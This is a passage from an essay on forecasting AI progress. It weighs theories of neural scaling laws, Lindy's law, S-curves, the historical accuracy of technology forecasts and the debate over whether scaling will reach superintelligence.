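Michaud and colleagues found this encouraging, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes between −1.04 and −1.44, which correspond to exponents between 0.04 and 0.44, a range so wide that the test was very unlikely to fail. A tenfold increase in model size would reduce the loss above the floor by 9 percent with the lowest exponent and by 64 percent with the highest.

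If the exponent for model size is a, the theory also predicts an exponent for data of a / (a + 1), which is always smaller. Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies 0.071 for data, but Kaplan measured 0.095. Sharma and Kaplan report that data exponents are slightly larger than size exponents in almost all studies, which counts against at least the simplest version of the theory.

Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. In the Pythia models, loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, so they must assume that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They also treat skills as independent, though some probably build on others.

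The theory implies no model size at which progress stops. The power law continues as long as the usefulness of rarer skills keeps falling along the same slope, where usefulness means how often a skill helps predict the training text. The theory also suggests that estimating this frequency for a given skill could help forecast how early a model should learn it.

### Overlapping features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the fact that language models must represent more things than they have dimensions. A model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. Models have widths of at most a few thousand but need to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as abstract concepts.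 They can do so through superposition, in which the directions for different tokens and concepts overlap slightly, so their representations interfere with one another.

Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be. When far more than m directions share an m-dimensional space, the typical squared overlap is about 1/m, and so is the loss from interference. Doubling the width halves this part of the loss, almost regardless of how common each feature is. If a model instead represented only the most common features, loss would follow a power law only if the feature frequencies did, as in Michaud's theory.

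Liu and colleagues examined four families of public models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between vectors in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted m^(−1). For the Chinchilla models, they calculated m^(−0.88).

These exponents are much larger than Kaplan's 0.076, partly because width grows far more slowly than the number of parameters. In the Chinchilla models, parameters grow as width to the power 2.52, so an exponent of 0.91 for width corresponds to about 0.36 for parameters. Liu and colleagues also subtract a floor from the loss before measuring the exponent, while Kaplan's formula has no floor.

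This theory matches real language models better than the other two do. Some of the agreement may come from a flexible fit, since the floor can differ between test texts and model families, and an error in the floor can offset an error in the exponent. But the measured overlaps don't depend on the floor, and they also agree with the theory.

The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the researchers expect the power law to end when a model's width equals its vocabulary size, because each token can then have its own direction. At Chinchilla's proportions, increasing the width from 5,000 to 50,000 would take about 330 times as many parameters. The power law might continue past that width if abstract concepts also need directions.

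Liu and colleagues think that making models wider is already becoming inefficient. Between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added layers instead. Extra layers reduce a different part of the loss, which comes from processing the text rather than representing it, and their theory has no formula for that part. The best-supported of these theories therefore covers models only up to about 70 billion parameters, well short of a trillion.

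*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, calls the causes of scaling laws "poorly understood". *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how theories of scaling laws apply to large language models. Some of these theories may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) presents a model that includes several earlier ones as special cases, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

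The choice of theory matters most to a forecaster when conditions change. New kinds of training text could change the exponent if the exponent depends on the dimension of the data or the frequency of skills, but would probably matter less if it comes from overlapping features. All three theories are compatible with a power law that continues past a trillion parameters, but none has given a confirmed prediction of where the law ends for language models.

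### Lindy's law

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that people who distrust all models of AI progress should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will, on average, continue for about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, the trend had lasted seven years, so Alexander concluded that it would probably last about another seven, with a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

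The calculation assumes that 2026 is a random moment in the life of the trend, so the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in all, and more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The probability of that is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22 percent

More generally, a trend that has lasted t years has a t / (t + y) chance of lasting at least another y.

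Under this formula, the median remaining life is seven years, but the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the rule to signals from alien technology, derives the distribution for the case where the *average* remaining life is proportional to age. If that average is seven years, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40 percent. Lindy's law is worded loosely enough to fit either calculation.

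Another difficulty, which *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises, is how to define the thing whose age matters. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main discoveries that led to language models. Starting the trend at some of them gives very different results:

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 years | 3% |
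| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Scaling of language models, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

Alexander admits that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction raises the same difficulty, since past cases alone don't determine which pattern to project. Alexander also applies the rule to the time before a trend "changes shape". The trend could change by speeding up, so the 22 percent includes the chance of faster progress as well as slower progress.

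### When the age of a trend is a good guide

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) criticized the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's use of the same formula. In 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, Gott gave it a 50 percent chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

Caves gives three cases in which the formula fails:

- **An atom.** It has an average lifetime of 20 minutes in an excited state and entered that state 15 minutes ago. The formula gives it a 20 percent chance of lasting at least another hour, but the true figure is 5 percent.
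- **A woman celebrating her 50th birthday.** The formula gives her a one in three chance of living past 150.
- **A timer set for 30 minutes.** It has been running for 20. The formula gives a one in three chance that it will go off in less than 10 minutes, when it certainly has exactly 10 left.

In each case, people know roughly how long such things last. Caves shows that they should keep their earlier beliefs about the total duration and rule out only durations shorter than the time already elapsed. Gott's formula is correct only for someone who knows of no relevant time scale.

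Some known facts about AI bear on how long the trend can last. If the compute used for leading models keeps growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, it will grow about 7,800-fold in seven years. That growth would require money, chips and electricity, and the stock of public text is limited as well. Alexander accepts that understanding the process is the best way to forecast, and offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who reject the existing models. It is a fair challenge to them, because anyone confident that progress will stop soon needs some reason to expect it to stop then rather than later.

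People may also notice trends late. A fad attracts the most attention near its peak, so someone who has just heard of it is probably not seeing it at a random moment. Suppose the chance of noticing a trend is proportional to the fraction of its lifespan that has passed. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², which again is about 40 percent. Far more people were following AI in 2026 than in 2019, so the objection has some merit.

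METR's doubling trend was still continuing in November 2026, six months after Alexander's post. But the formula had given that outcome a 93 percent chance, so the result barely tested the formula.

### S-curves and their missing dates

"All exponentials eventually become S-curves" is a common reply to forecasts of rapid AI progress. It is true of anything that can't grow forever, but it doesn't help predict when growth will slow.

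The standard S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. The percentage by which it falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 3 percent of the ceiling, the gap is 3 percent, which is too small to detect in data as noisy as METR's. Doubling the ceiling delays the slowdown by one doubling time. If two forecasters' ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, their dates for the slowdown therefore differ by about ten doubling times, or three years at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

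Besides the Wharton fit to METR's time horizons, Alexander gives two other examples on Astral Codex Ten of forecasters expecting a slowdown too early. Official forecasters assumed year after year that growth in solar power was about to level off, but it continued at the same rate. United Nations forecasters likewise expected the fall in birth rates to level off, but rates kept falling in country after country.

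Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. The airspeed record, which he also discusses, did level off. Three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets, had raised it. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better type replaced it. The last type, ramjets, reached about 3,500 kilometers per hour, and progress stopped there partly because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Extending the trend would have given correct forecasts through several changes of engine and then failed. Alexander thinks that a good engineer could have calculated the limit of ramjets and a good economist could have foreseen the lack of funding.

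If AI progress is also a series of S-curves, a forecast depends on how soon the next invention arrives. Alexander's list of discoveries has a 43-year gap between the multilayer neural networks of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The later gaps are seven, five and two years. This looks like acceleration, but the gaps may also be shorter because people remember recent inventions better and are more likely to list minor ones.

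Some forecasters trust the overall curve more than any explanation of it. They argue that people who study the known causes of progress tend to overestimate obstacles because they can't imagine the inventions that will overcome them. One forum commenter replied that trusting the curve would have failed badly for anyone forecasting Spain's economy in 2009. How often the approach works depends on which trends are included, and two groups of researchers have tested it on a large set of technologies.

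### The record for other technologies

For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The series covered 10 to 39 years. For each past date, the researchers fitted several formulas to the earlier data and compared the predictions with what happened later.

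The best formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. A generalized version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did almost as well. Production usually grew exponentially, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors also tend to be in the same direction and of similar size. If a forecast based on effort, such as total production, agrees with one based on time, the agreement is therefore only weak evidence for either.

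More complicated formulas did worse. One that combined time with total production fitted past data well but gave such poor forecasts that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecast was, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5 percentage points per year. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five.

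Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a similar method on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year brings the usual improvement plus a random shock that never goes away. With the drift estimated from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ² / m

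The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from uncertainty about the drift, and it dominates in long forecasts from short records. Solar panels have yearly shocks of about 15 percent, which gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Error with 5 past changes | Error with 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 1.4 |
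| 10 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.5 | Factor of 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew at about the predicted rate as forecasts reached further ahead, but they were larger overall than predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. A version of the model that allows for these runs matched the errors well. In the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted. The errors include those from the occasional technology whose trend changed abruptly.

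This is a good record for such a simple method, but the choice of technologies makes it look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved at a statistically significant rate, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They judged this from each technology's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have known.

Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, those that improved faster also improved more erratically. Extending that relationship to METR's time horizons gives a rough estimate of forecast error. With a doubling every seven months, six years of data and a forecast 20 months ahead, the typical error is a factor of about 3.9. METR's old trend missed the November 2026 figure by almost exactly that much, so its error was ordinary by the standards of other technologies. The close match is partly luck, because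 Farmer and Lafond studied costs and none of their technologies improved as fast as METR's time horizons.

### Gradual progress or jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued from the history of technology that AI will improve fairly smoothly. He reasons that many people work on anything obviously valuable, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of money and effort. He sees no good reason to treat AI as an exception, whereas he thinks there were excellent reasons to expect a jump with nuclear weapons.

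Yudkowsky thinks sudden jumps are much more likely. He points to small startups that succeed where large companies have failed, and compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out below a critical threshold and sustains itself above it. If AI has a similar threshold, a smooth trend below it is weak evidence about what happens above it.

In an online discussion of the dispute, a critic objected that Christiano's rule depends on how one defines a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the rule could say that the relevant field had been small. Another participant answered that progress should be smoother in broader fields because jumps in their many parts average out. The critic was not fully convinced, because a jump in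 one part can matter far more than the average suggests.

The two sides came closer to agreeing about the effect of fundamentally new ideas. The critic suggested that the first version is often only slightly better than existing technology, so the idea changes the rate of progress without causing a jump. Christiano thought that new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones and attract attention and money well before overtaking them. Forecasters could then track both technologies and see the crossover coming. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples.

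Christiano was less certain than his argument may suggest. He gave about a 30 percent chance that the world economy would double within one year without first doubling within four years, and a 10 to 20 percent chance of the more extreme kind of scenario that Yudkowsky expects. He had meant the first scenario to be faster than any historical precedent. When a participant found two apparent precedents in estimates for the period around the agricultural revolution, Christiano conceded the error, though he doubted the estimates.

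The effect of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index looks more like a change of slope than a jump, which fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But extending the earlier trend still gave poor forecasts, so progress can be both gradual and hard to predict. The case also doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim about a threshold, which AI may not have reached.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks

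Erdil argues against extrapolating to tasks that AI can't yet do, and gives examples of forecasters who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they had. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. At the rate they estimated, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 an influential study of jobs assumed that computers would do best at tasks that a programmer could specify in advance. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do, which did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

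Most of these forecasters extended a list of abilities instead of a measured quantity, so their failures are evidence against predicting the next tasks from the current ones, but not directly against METR's method. Much of what trillion-parameter models now do did not appear on any chart in 2020.

Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that such tasks are possible with limited resources. The brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years (about a billion seconds). Training runs for leading AI models had already exceeded that by 2025. Developers also have at least as much data as the brain does for most tasks, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm.

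A physical limit on computation implies that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find such an algorithm. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find a comparable one is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between what developers have used so far and 10⁴⁵. If they have used 10³⁰ operations and multiply this by 1,000 by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 remaining powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the real chance is significantly higher than 10 percent because developers can use a worse algorithm and compensate with more compute.

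The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁶ operations were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 50 percent instead of 20. The even spread over powers of ten is also an assumption made in ignorance, much like the random moment in Lindy's law. Erdil's method can show that an ability nobody has yet measured may be close, but it can't predict when it will arrive as precisely as a trend can.

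## Whether it was foreseeable and what the precedent is worth

Long before GPT-3, a few people expected large neural networks to succeed. That doesn't settle whether the success was foreseeable, because people can be right on thin evidence, and these early believers rarely had language models in mind.

### What people expected before 2021

Gwern credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with the best early forecast. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that a robot vision program would need about a billion instructions per second to match the human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put human-level performance at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He then extended a chart of computing power per dollar from 1900 to 1997 and concluded that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s.

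Moravec's forecast is about the price of computing. It gives no model sizes or losses, and it was wrong about who would pay. Moravec thought nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human, so AI researchers would have to wait for affordable hardware. That fits AlexNet, which a graduate student built in 2012 with two gaming graphics cards, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out, but not trillion-parameter models, which exist because companies bought expensive hardware in bulk instead of waiting.

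Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, came closer. While at Google, he told David Beyer that anyone who trains a very large, deep network on a lot of data "will almost necessarily succeed". He argued that because neurons are slow, yet people recognize objects in a fraction of a second, the brain must need only a few steps, each involving many neurons at once. He concluded that a network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to do the same. Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015* quotes him making a similar claim that year.

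But Sutskever was talking about supervised learning, in which every training example is labeled with the right answer, whereas language models learn from raw text. In the same interview he called unsupervised learning "mysterious" and said it had no important application yet, although he expected a great many once researchers understood it. He was right about scale in general but didn't yet know how to apply it to language.

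In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter little. He listed seven things that do matter, including compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at large scale. When he first saw language models improve with size in 2019, he considered it "a 50/50 thing".

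A forecast of 50 percent deserves credit if most people would have said 5 percent, because it gave the actual outcome ten times the probability they would have. But someone who forecasts 50 percent is still far from thinking the outcome obvious.

In 2004, claims that more computing power would lead to intelligence sounded like numerology to Gwern. By 2020 Gwern had largely accepted them, but still expected the next GPT to have closer to 100 billion parameters than 175 billion, and thought growth beyond 100 billion might be hard to justify.

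Nicholas Carlini, who studied language models professionally and had seen the same results as the believers, was further off. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) writes, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." In talks from about 2018 to 2021, he had treated the models as "fun toys" without practical use, and neither GPT-3 nor PaLM changed his view. He thought that training a model to predict the next token would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs or give the model any internal picture of the world.

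### Hindsight and selection

People tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, and to remember their own earlier estimates as more accurate than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Gwern describes a likely case in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022. In Gwern's account, most researchers at first found the GPT-3 paper disappointing. Half a year later, many said they had predicted the result all along, and by 2022 it seemed boringly obvious that a bigger model would do better. Kaplan's scaling laws had been public the whole time. Gwern had taken a side in this argument and doesn't count who said what, so the account is one participant's impression.

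Written records are a partial defense against faulty memory. Carlini went back to his old talks, while Amodei was recalling his 50 percent figure seven years later. Amodei also dates the document to 2017 but says that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. That is an ordinary slip, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, concludes that he is not rewriting history. Still, the 2020 scaling study he co-wrote is better evidence of what he was prepared to claim at the time, and it warned that its own laws would break down.

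Selection is a separate problem, because people usually look for the forecasters who were right about GPT-3 only after seeing GPT-3. Suppose that 5 percent of forecasters have a method that is right 80 percent of the time, and that the others are right 20 percent of the time. A forecaster who has been right once then has a 17 percent chance of having the good method, which rises to 46 percent after a second success. One success should raise a listener's trust a lot, but most forecasters with one success in this example were lucky.

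Gwern writes that in 2010 a moderate-sized conference room could have held everyone who really believed in deep learning, and names five people who foresaw its rise: Moravec, Sutskever, Amodei, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg. With so few believers, pure luck is a less plausible explanation than it would be if thousands had guessed. But the five shared much the same theory, so their success is closer to one correct guess than to five.

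It is also possible to select among one person's forecasts. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec sets out how his own expectations changed:

| When he made the forecast | When computers would match the brain | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | In about 10 years | A project like Apollo, costing a few billion dollars |
| Late 1970s | In about 20 years | As much effort as the weapons laboratories put in |
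| Mid-1980s | 2020 or 2030 | A $10,000 computer |
| 1990s | About 2030 | A $1,000 computer |

Over the same period, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold. His forecasts from the 1970s weren't strictly wrong, because they depended on projects that nobody started. But they would have badly misled anyone who heard them and expected human-level robots by the end of the century. People who cite his success usually cite the later dates.

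The *State of AI Report* keeps a complete record of its forecasts, which is rare. Each year it makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. A reader who saw only the 33 successes would think the forecasters were remarkably accurate. Even the full score is a poor measure of skill, because it depends on how bold the predictions were.

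Forecasters can do better than that when they predict a benchmark score a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was 20 points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench.

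### What the evidence supported in 2020

By mid-2020 a careful reader had Kaplan's formulas and GPT-3's loss, which was close to the curve they predicted. This was strong evidence that loss would keep falling with another tenfold increase in compute, but much weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase, because the formulas contradicted each other well before that point.

The evidence for trillion-parameter models came mostly from engineering and budgets. By October 2020, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a Microsoft team had already reached trillion-parameter scale in training, and several companies could afford the cost Gwern estimated. Even without the loss curve, which gave companies a reason to build such a model, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that someone would probably do so within a few years.

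Very few people made specific forecasts about abilities. In December 2020 Gwern noted that almost no researcher would say publicly what a model with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters could do. One exception was Lukas Finnveden, who forecast average benchmark scores that year. Carlini's doubts about practical use were therefore defensible in 2019, but much less so by 2022, when he still dismissed a model that could explain jokes.

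### Goodman's riddle

In 2020, even a forecaster who trusted every measurement had to decide which quantity to extrapolate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that past observations alone don't determine which one to choose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* begins with two generalizations. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that all the men in the room are. The claim about copper is lawlike, which means it also covers cases that haven't arisen. If a spoon were made of copper, it would conduct electricity, but a man wouldn't become a third son by walking into the room.

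Goodman then invented the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two hypotheses give different predictions for the color of any emerald first examined after that date.

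Speakers of a language whose basic color words were "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green", so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject the word. Goodman's answer was that people should prefer words they have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this doesn't solve the problem.

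Kaplan's transformers were dense, meaning every parameter was active, so their losses fit a law about total parameters and a law about active parameters equally well. More dense training runs would not have shown which count to use. The choice matters for a sparse model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for which Kaplan's formula gives a loss of 1.36 nats with the total count and 1.77 with the active count.

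From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameters and compute grew together, loss fell and abilities improved, so a forecaster could have extended any of the four trends. After that, the four stopped moving together. Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher with the same compute, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used far more training compute than GPT-3 but has fewer active parameters. Reasoning models improved through a later stage of training that Kaplan's loss doesn't measure.

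How entrenched a quantity was would have been a bad guide to whether to extrapolate it, because parameter count was the usual way to describe a model. After GPT-3, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2⁴². By 2022, Gwern had read the Chinchilla study and switched from parameters to another quantity. He predicted that scaling would continue but that dense models would stop growing at about PaLM's size. His prediction has held up well among models with published designs.

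The claim that each year's best model has more parameters than the last turned out to resemble the claim about third sons, because it was true only of the few models that happened to exist. Unlike Goodman's gem expert, forecasters don't have to wait for the date to arrive, because they can train small models in which the quantities vary separately. Hoffmann and colleagues did this by varying model size while holding compute fixed, and a team with Kaplan's budget could have trained small sparse models in 2020.

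### Testing the precedent

Doubters were wrong about trillion-parameter models, but this precedent suggests they are wrong about the next forecast only if the new case resembles the old one in the ways that made the old forecast succeed. Many forecasts that failed also looked promising. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years.

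Carlini's better example is NASA, whose share of the US federal budget was 0.1 percent in 1958. The share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, to about 4 percent. An intelligent observer in the mid-1960s might have expected a moon base and people on Mars. The engineering had worked, but within five years NASA's share of the budget had halved, and it never recovered.

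These cases suggest six questions to ask about any new extrapolation:

1. **Can anyone measure the quantity?** Minsky had no scale of intelligence on which to plot a machine's progress, so he had no trend to extend.
2. **Has the fit predicted held-out cases?** A curve can pass through every known point and still fail on the next one, as the Chinchilla formula did in the tests by Videau and colleagues.
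3. **How far beyond the data does it reach?** Small errors in a slope grow with distance.
4. **Does the method stay the same?** A law fitted to one kind of model or training may not cover another.
5. **Will someone supply the resources?** NASA's history shows how quickly the answer can change.
6. **Has anyone tested the link to the outcome that matters?** An accurate forecast of loss is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a job.

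The table applies them to three claims. Superintelligence here means AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

| Question | Loss at ten times the compute | Trillion-parameter models, as seen from 2020 | Superintelligence from further scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure it? | Yes | Yes, by counting parameters | Only in part, with benchmarks |
| Held-out success? | Yes, usually within 1 percent with the best methods | GPT-3's loss was close to the trend, but nobody had tested a forecast of size | On some benchmarks, over short distances |
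| How far? | One power of ten | About 6 times GPT-3's size and 670 times that of Kaplan's largest model | Unknown |
| Same method? | Yes, if the developer keeps the recipe | No, developers switched to sparse models | No, it has already changed and probably will again |
| Resources? | Often available | Affordable, but few companies were willing | Very large so far, but each step costs more |
| Link to the outcome? | Not needed, because loss is the outcome | Tested for average benchmark scores, up to GPT-3 | Tested mostly on tasks with checkable answers |

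The forecast of loss does well on every question. The forecast of trillion-parameter models has a mixed record, and it came true even though the method changed. It is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a forecast that comes true in an unexpected way is little evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. It also shows that a claim can do badly on these questions and still come true, since they test only how much an extrapolation supports the claim, and other evidence may support it too.

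The precedent is weakest for forecasts of superintelligence, mainly because nobody knows how far away it is. In 2020 a forecaster knew exactly how much larger a trillion-parameter model would be than existing ones. Nobody knows what loss, compute or benchmark score would correspond to superintelligence, so forecasters can't tell where on the curve to look.

The precedent does count against people who are sure that scaling will soon stop working but can't say why. Carlini still expects some obstacle but admits he has no idea what it will be. He wonders whether, when a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, people who doubt it will hold for another three should have to explain why.

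### The dispute over superintelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence are older than scaling laws. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, a deadline that is still some years off. His reasoning was much like Moravec's, based on the processing power of the brain and the rate of hardware improvement.

Amodei makes the believers' case from more recent evidence. He told Patel that he was 90 percent confident of seeing "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, mainly because reinforcement learning now shows the same pattern as earlier training on text. On mathematics contests and many other tasks, a model's score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training time. He also expects the skills to spread. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds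 of text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web pages and began to generalize. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers add more kinds of tasks.

The failure of past objections also supports the believers' case. Critics have repeatedly named limits that language models would supposedly never pass, and Carlini points out that none was a physical law like the one that keeps a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon. In March 2025 the last barrier he could think of was the creation of new knowledge, and AI has since passed it in mathematics. He also saw signs of a plateau in OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests, but the plateau didn't last. Carlini joined Anthropic the week after he published the essay, but it gives equal room to the case against rapid progress.

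The best-known sceptics accept that scaling has worked. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who says that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI.

Their strongest argument is that the models need far more experience than people do to learn. A teenager in Florida can learn to drive with about 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's driverless system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Language models train on trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. If people have a way of learning that these systems lack, more compute may keep adding skills where data are plentiful but never produce a general ability to learn. LeCun's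 startup, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that learn how the world works by predicting abstract summaries of what they observe.

Patel also objected that the scaling laws for text were public and covered many orders of magnitude, but no one has published a comparable law for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't check Amodei's claim against held-out runs as they could check Kaplan's.

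Amodei agrees that the difference in learning efficiency is a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. He compares a model's initial training to something between human learning and evolution, which gave people's brains a head start. The analogy doesn't show that the gap will close. But a system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still overtake people in fields like mathematics and coding, where practice is easy to get and a program can check the answers.

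The objection is most serious for work in which feedback is slow or rare. Amodei's own remaining doubt is also about such work, and his examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel. The two sides therefore disagree less about the evidence so far than about whether skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be easily checked. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over. METR's November 2026 results were less encouraging, because models still did poorly on the tasks that required judgment.

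Past success doesn't identify the right expert either. Sutskever and Amodei are both on Gwern's list of people who foresaw the rise of deep learning. Sutskever now says that 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling" and that the field is returning to an "age of research", while Amodei says he has seen almost nothing that conflicts with his 2017 hypothesis.

Cost makes the dates more uncertain. If scores rise with the logarithm of training compute, each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. At the recent growth rate of 3.6 times a year, the thousandfold increase in Carlini's example would take about five and a half years, and someone would have to fund it throughout. Fortune (2026) reports that other companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but that Amodei is keeping Anthropic's spending lower because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.
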